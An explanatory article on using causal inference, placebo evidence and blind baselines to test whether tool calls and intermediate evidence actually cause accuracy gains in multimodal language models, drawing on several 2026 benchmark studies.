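# Accuracy gains without evidence use: how to test whether intermediate evidence causes a model's answers

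## What does it mean for an accuracy gain not to come from the evidence?

Many language models (programs that continue text and often read images too) now take other steps before answering a question, such as enlarging part of a photograph, searching the web, running code or writing out their reasoning. Systems that do this often score higher on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Developers commonly credit the higher score to whatever the model gathered on the way, but the score alone cannot show that this material caused the gain.

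*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked what a glove in a picture of street food was made of. The model wrote a few lines of Python, ran them in a code interpreter and then answered. The code only loaded the original picture and displayed it again, with no cropping, zooming or other processing, so it gave the model no new information. A second model, which had no tools and reasoned only in words, answered correctly at the first try. The question therefore needed no code, although the first model, which was trained differently, might still have failed without it. Most of the problems that the study's two tool-using models solved were also solved without tools. At least one tool-free setting solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved.

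Accuracy is the share of benchmark questions that a system answers correctly. An accuracy gain is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between a system with some added ability and a comparison system without it, so a rise from 75% to 81% is a gain of 6 points. A tool call is text that the model writes in an agreed format and other software executes. The observation is whatever the software sends back to the model. A run is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt through any tool calls to the final answer (papers often call it a trajectory or rollout). Direct inference means answering the same question without tools or any other intermediate help. Intermediate evidence is any material that enters a run between the question and the answer, such as a cropped image, a tool result, a retrieved document, or a written reasoning step.

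### Three routes to an answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, draw the situation as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly influences. Their graph covers models that crop and zoom, and it has five quantities: the image *I*, the question *Q*, the model's action *T* (the tool call), the observation *O* and the final answer *Y*. For a run with a single call, three rules generate everything:

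$$T \leftarrow f(I, Q), \qquad O \leftarrow E(I, T), \qquad Y \leftarrow f(I, Q, T, O)$$

Here *f* is the model and *E* is the cropping software. The same model writes the call and the answer, which matters, because anything it has written in the call is still in front of it when it answers. The image and the question can therefore affect the answer in three ways:

- by the direct route, $(I,Q) \to Y$, on which the model answers from the image as it first saw it;
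- through the observation, $T \to O \to Y$, on which the call selects a region and the content of the returned crop informs the answer;
- by a shortcut, $T \to Y$, on which the call changes the answer whatever comes back. Wang and colleagues give the example of a zoom call that raises the model's confidence in a guess it had already made.

The glove example fits this graph. The observation was a copy of *I*, so the route through *O* added no information to what the model already had from the direct route. If the call had any effect, it was through the shortcut or by giving the model a second look at the same picture.

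Longer runs chain several such graphs, so an early crop can also influence where the model looks next. The graph needs only small changes for other kinds of evidence. In a web search, *T* is the query and *O* is the returned pages. Written reasoning is harder to fit because the model writes the step itself instead of getting it from outside software, so the action and the observation are the same thing.

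### Total, direct and indirect effects

Measuring how much each route contributes requires intervening on the run. An intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value, regardless of the value its usual causes would have produced. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X=x)$ for this operation, which removes every arrow pointing into *X* on the graph.

Experimenters interfere with tool calls, instead of sorting finished runs by whether they include a call, because models may not call at random. Suppose a model calls its tool mostly on hard questions. Runs with a call would then end in more wrong answers than runs without one, even if every call helped. Switching the tool on for all questions, then off for all questions, removes that connection between difficulty and calling.

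The average treatment effect is the mean change in the outcome when everyone moves from one setting to the other. With *X* = 1 for tools on, *X* = 0 for tools off, and *Y* = 1 for a correct answer, it is

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y \mid do(X=1)] - E[Y \mid do(X=0)]$$

where *E* now stands for the average. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, describes it as the quantity that an ideal randomised trial would yield. Applied to a tool as a whole, it is the total effect: the entire change in accuracy from switching the ability on, by whatever route. Wang and colleagues measured it for six models on five image benchmarks, changing the instructions so as to leave out the tool and keeping the model itself the same. The results ran from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 21.3. Even the largest of these figures leaves open which route produced it.

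Separating the routes is an old problem in medical statistics. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, treated it for exposures that cause disease partly through some intermediate condition, and Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, put it into the language of causal graphs. One of Pearl's examples is a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin may itself act on the disease. The natural indirect effect of the drug is the improvement that would follow if doctors withheld the drug from everybody but gave each patient the aspirin he or she would have taken while on it. For a tool, this means making no call and yet handing the model the observation that the call would have fetched:

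$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(0, O(1))] - E[Y(0, O(0))]$$

$Y(x, o)$ is the outcome when the tool setting is *x* and the observation is set to *o*, and $O(x)$ is the observation that occurs naturally under setting *x*.

There is a second way of cutting things up, and it is the more useful one here. As Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, set out, Robins and Greenland defined a "total indirect effect" that keeps the treatment on and changes only the intermediate, together with a "pure direct effect" that changes the treatment and holds the intermediate where it was:

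$$\text{TIE} = E[Y(1, O(1))] - E[Y(1, O(0))]$$

$$\text{PDE} = E[Y(1, O(0))] - E[Y(0, O(0))]$$

The two always sum to the total effect, because the middle term cancels. Pearl's indirect effect has this property only in linear models, where each cause adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin is held at its pre-treatment level of none, the drug does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, Pearl's indirect effect is zero too, yet the patient gets better on the drug. Robins and Greenland's version assigns the whole recovery to the indirect effect.

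The definition matters because a crop may well help only if the model has just generated text describing what to look for. Wang and colleagues give Pearl's formula, but when they measure the contribution of single crops, they leave the call in place and replace what it returns, which is closer to Robins and Greenland's pattern.

### An example with 200 questions

In a hypothetical example, one model attempts all 200 questions in a benchmark under three conditions. In the third, the experimenter uses placebo evidence, which is irrelevant material of the same form as the real evidence. Here, it is a crop of the same shape from another part of the image.

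| Condition | Tool call | What comes back | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | no | nothing | 150 | 75% |
| Tool use | yes | the crop the model asked for | 162 | 81% |
| Tool use with placebo evidence | yes | an irrelevant crop | 160 | 80% |

The accuracy gain, or total effect, is 81 − 75 = 6 points. Replacing the real crops with irrelevant ones lowers accuracy by 81 − 80 = 1 point. This is the evidence-mediated effect, the part of the gain that comes from the content of the evidence. The other 80 − 75 = 5 points are a shortcut effect, because they appear whether or not the crop shows anything relevant. A gain is hollow if little or none of it is evidence-mediated, and this gain is close to hollow.

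The subtraction relies on several assumptions. One is that the placebo neither helps nor harms accuracy. A random crop that happens to include the relevant object can reveal the answer, which makes the evidence look less useful than it was. A crop that misleads the model makes the evidence look more useful. Another assumption is that the placebo doesn't change the rest of the run, which is false for some models. Wang and colleagues saw models detect that the returned crop did not match the request and issue further calls, often until they reached their call limit. The subtraction also attributes any accuracy lost this way to the evidence, although the loss is partly a reaction to a faulty tool.

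The formula for the total indirect effect requires $O(0)$, the observation that arises when there is no call, but without a call there is no observation. The placebo stands in for it, and a different stand-in, such as a blank image or visual noise, may give a different answer. In medicine, the difficulty is that nobody can treat a patient, note how much aspirin the patient takes, and then start again with the same patient untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the exposure alone cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. An experimenter can restart a model from the same point as often as necessary, which largely removes that difficulty but leaves the problem of choosing a placebo.

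The measured contribution of the content also depends on whether it is added before or after the call. Suppose the experimenter also shows the model the real crops without any call, and it gets 158 questions right. The content now adds 4 points (158 against 150), whereas it added 1 point when the call was already there (162 against 160). Both figures are correct. On the simplest reading, the bare call already helps with most of the questions that a crop can help with, so the crop adds little after the call. The 1 point may therefore well understate what the crop could do alone. Guo and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind, in which they deleted the call from the record of a run and kept its result.

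Finally, the example treats its counts as exact. If the three conditions were independent samples of 200 questions, the standard error of a difference between two of them would be about 4 points, so a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions in every condition usually reduces this error. The 1-point difference, or two questions, is also a net figure, so the real crops might have corrected twelve answers and spoiled ten.

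### Other places a gain can come from

In the example, the same model was tested under all three conditions. Published comparisons often involve two systems that differ in more than the tool, so an accuracy gain has more possible sources.

- The call itself may shift the answer: Wang and colleagues found that even an irrelevant crop moved DeepEyes, one of their models, strongly towards the correct option, though it hardly moved another, Qwen3-VL-8B.
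- Extra computation can help, because every further word or image that a model processes gives it more calculation before it commits to an answer.
- Prompt wording changes along with the tool, and instructions for using a zoom function may also prompt the model to look carefully or to answer in a format that the scoring software reads more reliably.
- Training with a tool can improve the answers that a model gives without it.
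- Prior knowledge ought to cancel out, since both systems have it, but it turns up as a gain when the comparison system is a weaker model or when the tool prompt merely draws out what the model already knew.

Some of these contributions can raise accuracy while others lower it. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separated a total effect into parts by adding one ingredient at a time. One test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, with distracting text mixed in. The small model Qwen3-4B got 74.8% right when it reasoned in writing without tools. Putting the prompt into the format for tool use, without providing a tool, lowered accuracy to 70.9%. Letting the model call a dummy tool that returned nothing useful lowered it to 56.7%, and real tools raised it to 72.3%.

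The model scored 15.6 points higher with real tool results than with dummy ones, though comparing only the two ends would show a loss of 2.5 points and make the tools look useless. The 15.6 points may overstate the benefit of real results, because a dummy result can itself do damage. Still, whether the total effect is large, small or negative, it doesn't prove that the model used or ignored the evidence.

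### A real gain and its source

Wang and colleagues say the overall gain from visual tools "is real". The gain in the example with 200 questions is real too, since the tool-using system answered twelve more questions correctly. Comparing the two scores is enough to establish this, but the claim that the gain comes from the evidence is about a route on the causal graph, and testing it requires a different experiment.

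Which of the two matters depends on what someone wants to do with the result. A user who only needs correct answers to similar questions can rely on the full 6-point gain, even though a dummy tool would have supplied 5 of those points. A reviewer who plans to check answers by looking at the crops needs to know where the gain came from, because in most of these runs the crop was not why the model answered as it did. For an engineer deciding whether to build a sharper zoom function, the relevant gain is the 1 point that depended on what the crops showed.

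## Could the model have answered without the evidence?

The simplest way to test whether evidence contributed to an answer is to ask the question again without it. If the score barely falls, most of the questions did not require the evidence, even if the model used it when it was available. Researchers used this test long before models could crop images or search the web.

### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

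In natural language inference, a system reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, may be true or must be false. For SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, crowd workers read the premises and wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that the workers' wording gave clues to the labels. Workers often used words like "nobody" or "never" when writing false hypotheses, and often replaced a specific word such as "dog" with "animal" when writing true ones. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 67.0% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that a hypothesis-only model tested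 by Poliak and colleagues in 2018 did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which the classifier got right without the premise, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three systems that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the clues.

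Questions about pictures had the same weakness. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal et al., 2017) was one of several papers to show that leading visual question answering systems exploited language priors, which are regularities in the questions and answers that make one answer likely even without the picture.

### Large models with the images removed

Large multimodal models can draw on far more general knowledge in a blind test, where the image is withheld. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on questions from six image and video benchmarks, without providing the images or mentioning that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. This somewhat overstates how well they could work out the answers without the images, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks,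 VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get about half of those right.

Blind success can come from general knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for both in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. Without the images, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark. To find learnable patterns, they trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers from four fifths of a benchmark and scored it on the remaining fifth, holding out each fifth in turn. On MMMU, this training lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so blind success there comes mostly from what models already know. VSI-Bench asks about things like the number and size of objects in videos, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer 2. Training raised the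 score on that benchmark by 17.9 points.

A blind test without training would have missed those patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark whose creators had already removed questions that models could answer blind. Training raised the scores by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

Such patterns can also produce an accuracy gain that looks like better vision. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its accuracy rose 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%. Without the video, it rose 18.8 points, so nearly all of the improvement could have come without using the video.

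Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a reason why ordinary training does so little to prevent this. Training lowers a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Let *A* be the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is exactly

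$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

*H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and *I* is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, *I* is close to zero and the two models look almost equally good in training. Across ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, Ahmed and colleagues found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points.

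The blind score also depends on how the experimenter withholds the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, the model did better in 23 of 30 subjects when nobody mentioned the missing image, and worse in five. A researcher who tells the model that the evidence is missing may therefore underestimate how many questions the model can answer without it.

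One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models got right this way. This cut MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope pictures, from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so poor vision alone can't explain the result. The filter also removes questions that models guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions, so the filter would remove about half of a benchmark even if no model could beat chance without the image. All three models got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so any of them that gave the same answers with the image would score zero. For this reason, Asadi and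 colleagues use the cleaned scores only to compare the three models with one another.

### Taking away the tool but leaving the picture

For a tool such as cropping, the relevant baseline is direct inference, in which the model answers from the original image without calling the tool. Removing the whole image would also remove information the model had before it called the tool. Wang and colleagues used the direct-inference baseline in their August 2026 causal audit.

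The six models have publicly available weights. Five of them request a crop through a fixed command, while Thyme writes Python code to make one. For direct inference, Wang and colleagues used a prompt that left out the tool but still asked each model to reason step by step in writing. They also disabled the software that executes tool calls and kept the sampling settings the same. All five benchmarks test perception of fine detail, and they range from 191 questions (V\*) to 1,919 (MME-RealWorld-Lite). The table gives accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it, in percentage points.

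| Model | V\* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | +3.6 | −0.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 | +10.0 |
| Mini-o3 | +5.5 | +4.8 | +5.8 | +21.3 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | +11.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +4.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +6.8 | −1.3 |
| Thyme | +3.0 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +6.3 |

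DeepEyes's tool did not improve its accuracy on any of the five benchmarks. Mini-o3 improved on all five, and its accuracy on VisualProbe rose from 33.7% to 55.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 6.9 points on V\* but lost 3.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, so the value of cropping depends on the questions even for a single model.

The smaller gains are uncertain. The 5.5-point gain on V\* amounts to only ten or eleven questions, and the table calculates it from a run in which Mini-o3 scored 87.8% with its tool. When Wang and colleagues ran Mini-o3 with its tool under four random seeds, its accuracy averaged 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Measured from that average, the gain would be 2.8 points, about half as large. The 21.3-point gain on VisualProbe, which has 515 questions, is much too large to be explained by this kind of variation between runs.

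### Which questions the tools solved

A total effect is a net figure, so it can be zero even when the evidence corrects some answers and spoils as many others. Finding these changes requires comparing results question by question. Guo and colleagues did so on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. They ran Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which both write code to process images, once with their tools and once under a prompt that forbade code. They also trained another model, the Pure-Text Reasoner, on material from the same source as DeepEyesV2's training data, with the tool calls rewritten as ordinary reasoning. This model sees the image but reasons only in words.

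The overlaps mentioned earlier, 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme, come from the tool-free runs and the Pure-Text Reasoner combined. Guo and colleagues also sorted the runs in which a model called a tool by their results with and without it. A question whose result changes between two systems is a flip. The last two columns of the table give the flips in each direction as percentages of the runs with a call.

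| Comparison | Both right | Both wrong | Repaired with tools | Broken with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 against its tool-free self | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepEyesV2 against the Pure-Text Reasoner | 52.0 | 28.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Thyme against its tool-free self | 71.3 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Thyme against the Pure-Text Reasoner | 67.9 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every question, about 28,000 in all, but its accuracy was almost the same as it would have been without tools. Tool use corrected about a quarter of the answers the model got wrong without tools (9.3 of 38.3 percentage points) and introduced errors in about 15% of those it got right (9.4 of 61.7). The balance varied by benchmark. On TreeBench, which tests detailed perception in photographs, tools corrected 19.3% and introduced errors in 10.9%. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in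 images, they corrected 1.3% and introduced errors in 6.5%.

Outcomes do not show what the tool calls contributed, so Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, read each run that contained a call and judge whether the tool's output was new, whether it was correct and whether the model had used it properly. A run that passed on all three counts was a "genuine contribution". In mathematics, 40.4% of DeepEyesV2's runs passed, and the judge classed another 47.7% as "redundant confirmation", meaning that the tool mostly repeated what the model had already concluded. Redundant confirmation was also the most common label for charts (56.6%) and text in images (63.6%). In 63.7% of the runs on photographs, the judge found that the call had failed or added nothing. DeepEyesV2 without tools also solved 59.7% of the questions even where the judge found a genuine contribution.

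I would trust these labels less than the outcome counts.

The judge's instructions included each run's final score and a statement that new information should be rare, which pushes the labels towards redundancy. People checked 40% of the labels and broadly agreed with them. Still, the judge found a genuine contribution in all 31 of Thyme's tool-using runs on V\*, including nine that ended in a wrong answer.

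### How much overlap should one expect?

The 93.2% overlap needs to be compared with the overlap between two tool-enabled runs before it can show how much the tools helped. A model that samples its words will solve a slightly different set of questions each time, so even a second run with the same tools would miss some of the first run's successes. Only a shortfall beyond that is evidence about the tools. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that scores moved by at most 1.3 points, but two runs with the same score can still succeed on different questions, and the study does not report the overlap between two tool-enabled runs.

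The 93.2% also counts a question as solvable without tools if either of two systems answers it correctly. DeepEyesV2 without tools solved 85% of the questions it solved with them (52.3 out of every 61.6), and the Pure-Text Reasoner accounts for the rest of the 93.2%. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 without tools missed 9.9% of the questions it solved with them and the Pure-Text Reasoner missed 12.8%, but only 2.4% were missed by both. DeepEyesV2 with tools still scored almost 5 points higher than either tool-free system, which the 2.4% alone would not suggest. Adding more systems raises the share of questions that at least one of them solves. Ahmed and colleagues report that 46.1% of their questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models, a figure that describes the questions more than it describes any single model.

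Thyme provides a rough version of the missing baseline. It called a tool in only 804 runs, about 3% of the total, so comparing it with the same model run without tools mostly compares runs that had no tool call in either case. The benchmark-by-benchmark figures from Guo and colleagues imply that the model without tools still missed about 9% of the questions Thyme had answered correctly. On MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, it missed about a third of them, although Thyme had called a tool on just eight of some 3,000 questions. Those losses must come from the changed prompt and from chance, not from losing the tools. DeepEyesV2 without tools missed 15%. If 9% would be lost even when no tools are involved, tools could explain perhaps 6 points of that, though the two models differ too much for the subtraction to be exact.

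### Switching a tool off by prompt

DeepEyesV2 learned to answer with code available, so a prompt that forbids code puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Guo and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution test. The prompt also changes how much the model writes. On V\*, the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it generated per question fell from 354 with tools to 56 without. On MathVision, the average rose from 904 to 1,626. The comparison therefore changes the amount of written reasoning as well as access to the tool.

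An unfamiliar prompt can make a tool look more necessary than it is. DeepEyesV2 scored 41.5% on TreeBench with tools and 33.1% without, an apparent gain of 8.4 points. The Pure-Text Reasoner, which never learned to use tools, scored 42.2%. Part of the 8.4 points may therefore come from the prompt disrupting how DeepEyesV2 usually works. Training differences also complicate this interpretation, because a model's accuracy without tools can change as it learns to use them.

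Even the wording of the tool-free prompt can decide the result. Guo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested Thyme on V\* and the two versions of HR-Bench. With tools, their scores agree to within 1.3 points. Without tools they differ by about 4 points on each benchmark:

| Thyme's accuracy (%) | V\* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tools, Guo and colleagues | 82.7 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
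| With tools, Wang and colleagues | 83.2 | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Without tools, Guo and colleagues | 83.8 | 78.5 | 72.3 |
| Without tools, Wang and colleagues | 80.2 | 74.7 | 68.2 |

One study's results suggest that Thyme's tools add 3 to 5 points, while the other's suggest they add roughly nothing. The most likely cause of this difference is the prompt, which explicitly forbade code in one study and only left out the tool in the other, although the evaluations also differed in other details. In the audit, Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions on V\*, which is another reason to doubt that calls produced the whole 3-point gain there.

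### Answerable without the evidence, but still using it

A model that can answer correctly without tools may still use the evidence they return. Someone who knows the capital of Australia might look it up anyway, read the page carefully and find the answer they expected. They would have given the same answer without the atlas, but a different entry might have changed their mind. Similarly, in the 52.3% of DeepEyesV2's runs that were right both with and without tools, the model may have relied on the tool's output in some and ignored it in others.

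An answer alone does not show whether a model used the evidence it was given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point about images and notes that comparing the answer with one given without seeing the picture is only a proxy for whether the model ignored the image. Asadi and colleagues do not claim from their own results that models never use images.

The pessimistic reading was mostly wrong in one study of language inference. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked examples from SNLI and a related dataset that simple models could label from clues such as those in the hypothesis. They then rewrote the context by hand to change the correct label while keeping the clues the same. In one example, the original premise describes a little girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis says she is riding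 it in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old label and been wrong. RoBERTa, a language model that Srikanth and Rudinger had trained on the full, clue-ridden data, got at least 75% of the 600 edited examples right for every kind of change except turning a hypothesis that might be true into one that must be true, where it got 42% right. So it mostly used the context, even though it could have ignored it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and datasets but found that some models trained on full inputs still rely on the clues, depending on the task and the data.

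## What happens when the evidence is replaced with something irrelevant?

Withholding a tool removes the evidence, but it also removes the tool's instructions, the act of calling it, the text the model would have written around the call and, with a cropping tool, a second look at the picture. Losing any of these could lower accuracy. Placebo evidence replaces the real evidence with something irrelevant and leaves nearly everything else in place, so any drop in accuracy comes from either the missing content or the model's reaction to the wrong content. A placebo can also reveal reliance that a blind test would miss, because a wrong crop may mislead a model that could have answered without one.

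### Swapping every crop during the run

Wang and colleagues used placebos on the six cropping models in their audit. Each model requested crops as usual, but the software discarded the real crop and returned a replacement of the same shape. The main replacement was a random crop from elsewhere in the same picture. They also tried an image of randomly coloured pixels and a plain black image. The software replaced every crop in the run, up to a limit of twelve calls, and the model could respond by looking elsewhere, asking again or answering.

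Swapping the crops while the run is under way means the model never sees a real crop and so cannot write about one, but it can still choose each crop in response to the last. It would be simpler to swap the images in a finished run and keep the text, but the text would leak information from the real crops. Suppose a model zooms in on a shop sign and writes "the sign says Bakery". After the image is swapped, the word "Bakery" is still in the text, so the model can name the shop without seeing the sign. An experimenter could avoid this leak by replaying only the coordinates of the original crops, but then the model could not choose its next crop based on what it had just seen.

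The table shows the results on V\*, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Change from real crops (points) | Calls per question, real → random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | −2.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | −48.2 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
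| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | −60.7 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | −64.2 | 2.1 → 9.1 |

DeepEyes requests a crop for almost every question, but its accuracy barely depends on what the crop shows. On the other four benchmarks, random crops changed its accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.3 points. In one run, it suggested that a glove was rubber, zoomed in to confirm this and received pure noise. It then wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material" and answered "rubber".

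Thyme's accuracy is just as stable, but for a different reason. It rarely calls its tool, so there is usually no crop to replace. Its 3-point gain on V\* amounts to about six questions, and with random crops it answered two fewer correctly. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, it gained 6.3 points from having the tool and scored another point higher with random crops. The content of the crops can therefore explain very little of Thyme's gain, which makes it the clearest hollow gain in the audit. The gain more likely came from the change of prompt.

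Pixel Reasoner's answers do depend on the content of the crops. On V\*, it answered seven more questions correctly with the tool than without it, and random crops reduced that gain by four. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, the tool raised its score by 10.0 points, but random crops then lowered it by 15.1, to 5.1 points below its score with no tool, so a wrong crop can evidently do harm.

### Models that keep asking

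Mini-o3 gained only 5.5 points from its tool but lost 64.2 when the crops were random. It kept requesting crops; if it had fallen back on the original picture, it would have lost only about as much as it had gained. When a random crop arrived in the glove question, Mini-o3 wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and chose another region. This is a sensible response to a badly aimed crop, but every further crop was wrong too. Mini-o3 reached the call limit in 84.8% of its runs, and a run that ended there without an answer counted as wrong.

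Retrying also helps to explain why the type of placebo mattered so much for Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 30.4% with random crops, 28.8% with noise and 61.8% with black images. The number of calls fits these scores better than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the model detects corrupted images but is misled by statistically plausible ones. Their suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because noise looks nothing like a photograph and lowered the score just as much as random crops did. The model averaged 6.5 calls with random crops and 7.2 with noise, but only 4.5 with black images. In the glove question, it output an apology for a technical problem with the black image, went back to the original picture and answered correctly. Mini-o3 kept retrying under all three placebos and scored lowest with black images, at 13.6%.

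To separate the effect of missing answers from that of missing evidence, Wang and colleagues repeated the random-crop test on V\*, but when a run reached the call limit, they told the model that it had no calls left and must answer immediately. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 23.6% to 36.6% for Mini-o3. These scores were still 18.1 and 51.2 points lower than with real crops.

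These remaining drops are still too large to be read as the value of the crops. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% with no tool, so even with a forced answer the random crops left it 11.2 points worse off than having no crops. Splitting its total effect in the way set out earlier gives

$$\underbrace{91.1 - 84.2}_{6.9} = \underbrace{(91.1 - 73.0)}_{18.1} + \underbrace{(73.0 - 84.2)}_{-11.2}$$

The sum is correct, but the second term, which should measure the effect of calling with an inert crop, also includes the accuracy lost to up to a dozen irrelevant pictures. The same loss inflates the first term. For Mini-o3, the two terms are 51.2 and −45.7, but it is implausible that making a call halves its accuracy in normal use.

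The large drops show that Mini-o3 and the Qwen models process the crops they receive, since a model that ignored its crops would not be expected to keep requesting new ones. It is a separate question how much of their accuracy gain comes from the real crops. Replacing one crop at a time and measuring the model's answer preference immediately afterwards is an easier way to test this.

Chance does not explain the drops either. In two repeats of the random-crop test with new seeds, Mini-o3 scored 22.5% and 24.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 36.1% and 28.8%.

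### A benchmark where the crops carry the gain

In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine models, including the commercial systems Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, replacing every returned crop with a black image. They also built a benchmark of 300 questions about crowded scenes such as bookcases, maps and shop shelves. In 99% of the questions, the relevant detail takes up at most a hundredth of the picture.

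On this benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3% without the tool, 56.0% with real crops and 12.0% with black ones. The gain of almost 40 points disappeared when the crops were black, so it depended on what the crops showed. On V\*, the nine models scored between 91.6% and 97.4% with real crops and still scored between 75.9% and 87.4% with black ones. The questions therefore partly determine whether a gain depends on the evidence. Most of V\* can be answered from the full picture, so a crop adds little.

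Black crops affected accuracy here too. On VisualNeedle, eight of the nine models did worse with black crops than with no tool, usually by a few points. On HR-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 90.5% with real crops and 38.5% with black ones, even though it still had the whole image in the black-crop test. It scored 47.5% with only the question and no image. Missing evidence can't explain a score below the one it got without an image, so the black crops must have disrupted its runs in some other way.

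### Keeping the call or keeping the result

The placebo tests above keep the call and change its result. Guo and colleagues also tried the reverse. They edited finished runs of DeepEyesV2 and Thyme before the model gave its final answer. In the format-only version, they kept the call, including its code, and replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the result-only version, they deleted the call and left the result where it had appeared.

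The table gives DeepEyesV2's accuracy in per cent. The last column comes from the runs in which the prompt forbade code.

| Benchmark | Full run | Call only | Result only | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| TreeBench (photographs) | 41.5 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 33.1 |
| V\* (photographs) | 82.2 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 80.6 |

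On MathVerse, emptying the code's results lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, or about 165 questions, which is well above the variation between repeated evaluations. With the results emptied, the model did about as well as it did with no tool, so the call on its own did not help. On ChartQA, by contrast, the full run beat the tool-free run by 4.8 points, and 3.8 of those points remained when the result was removed, so most of the gain did not depend on the result.

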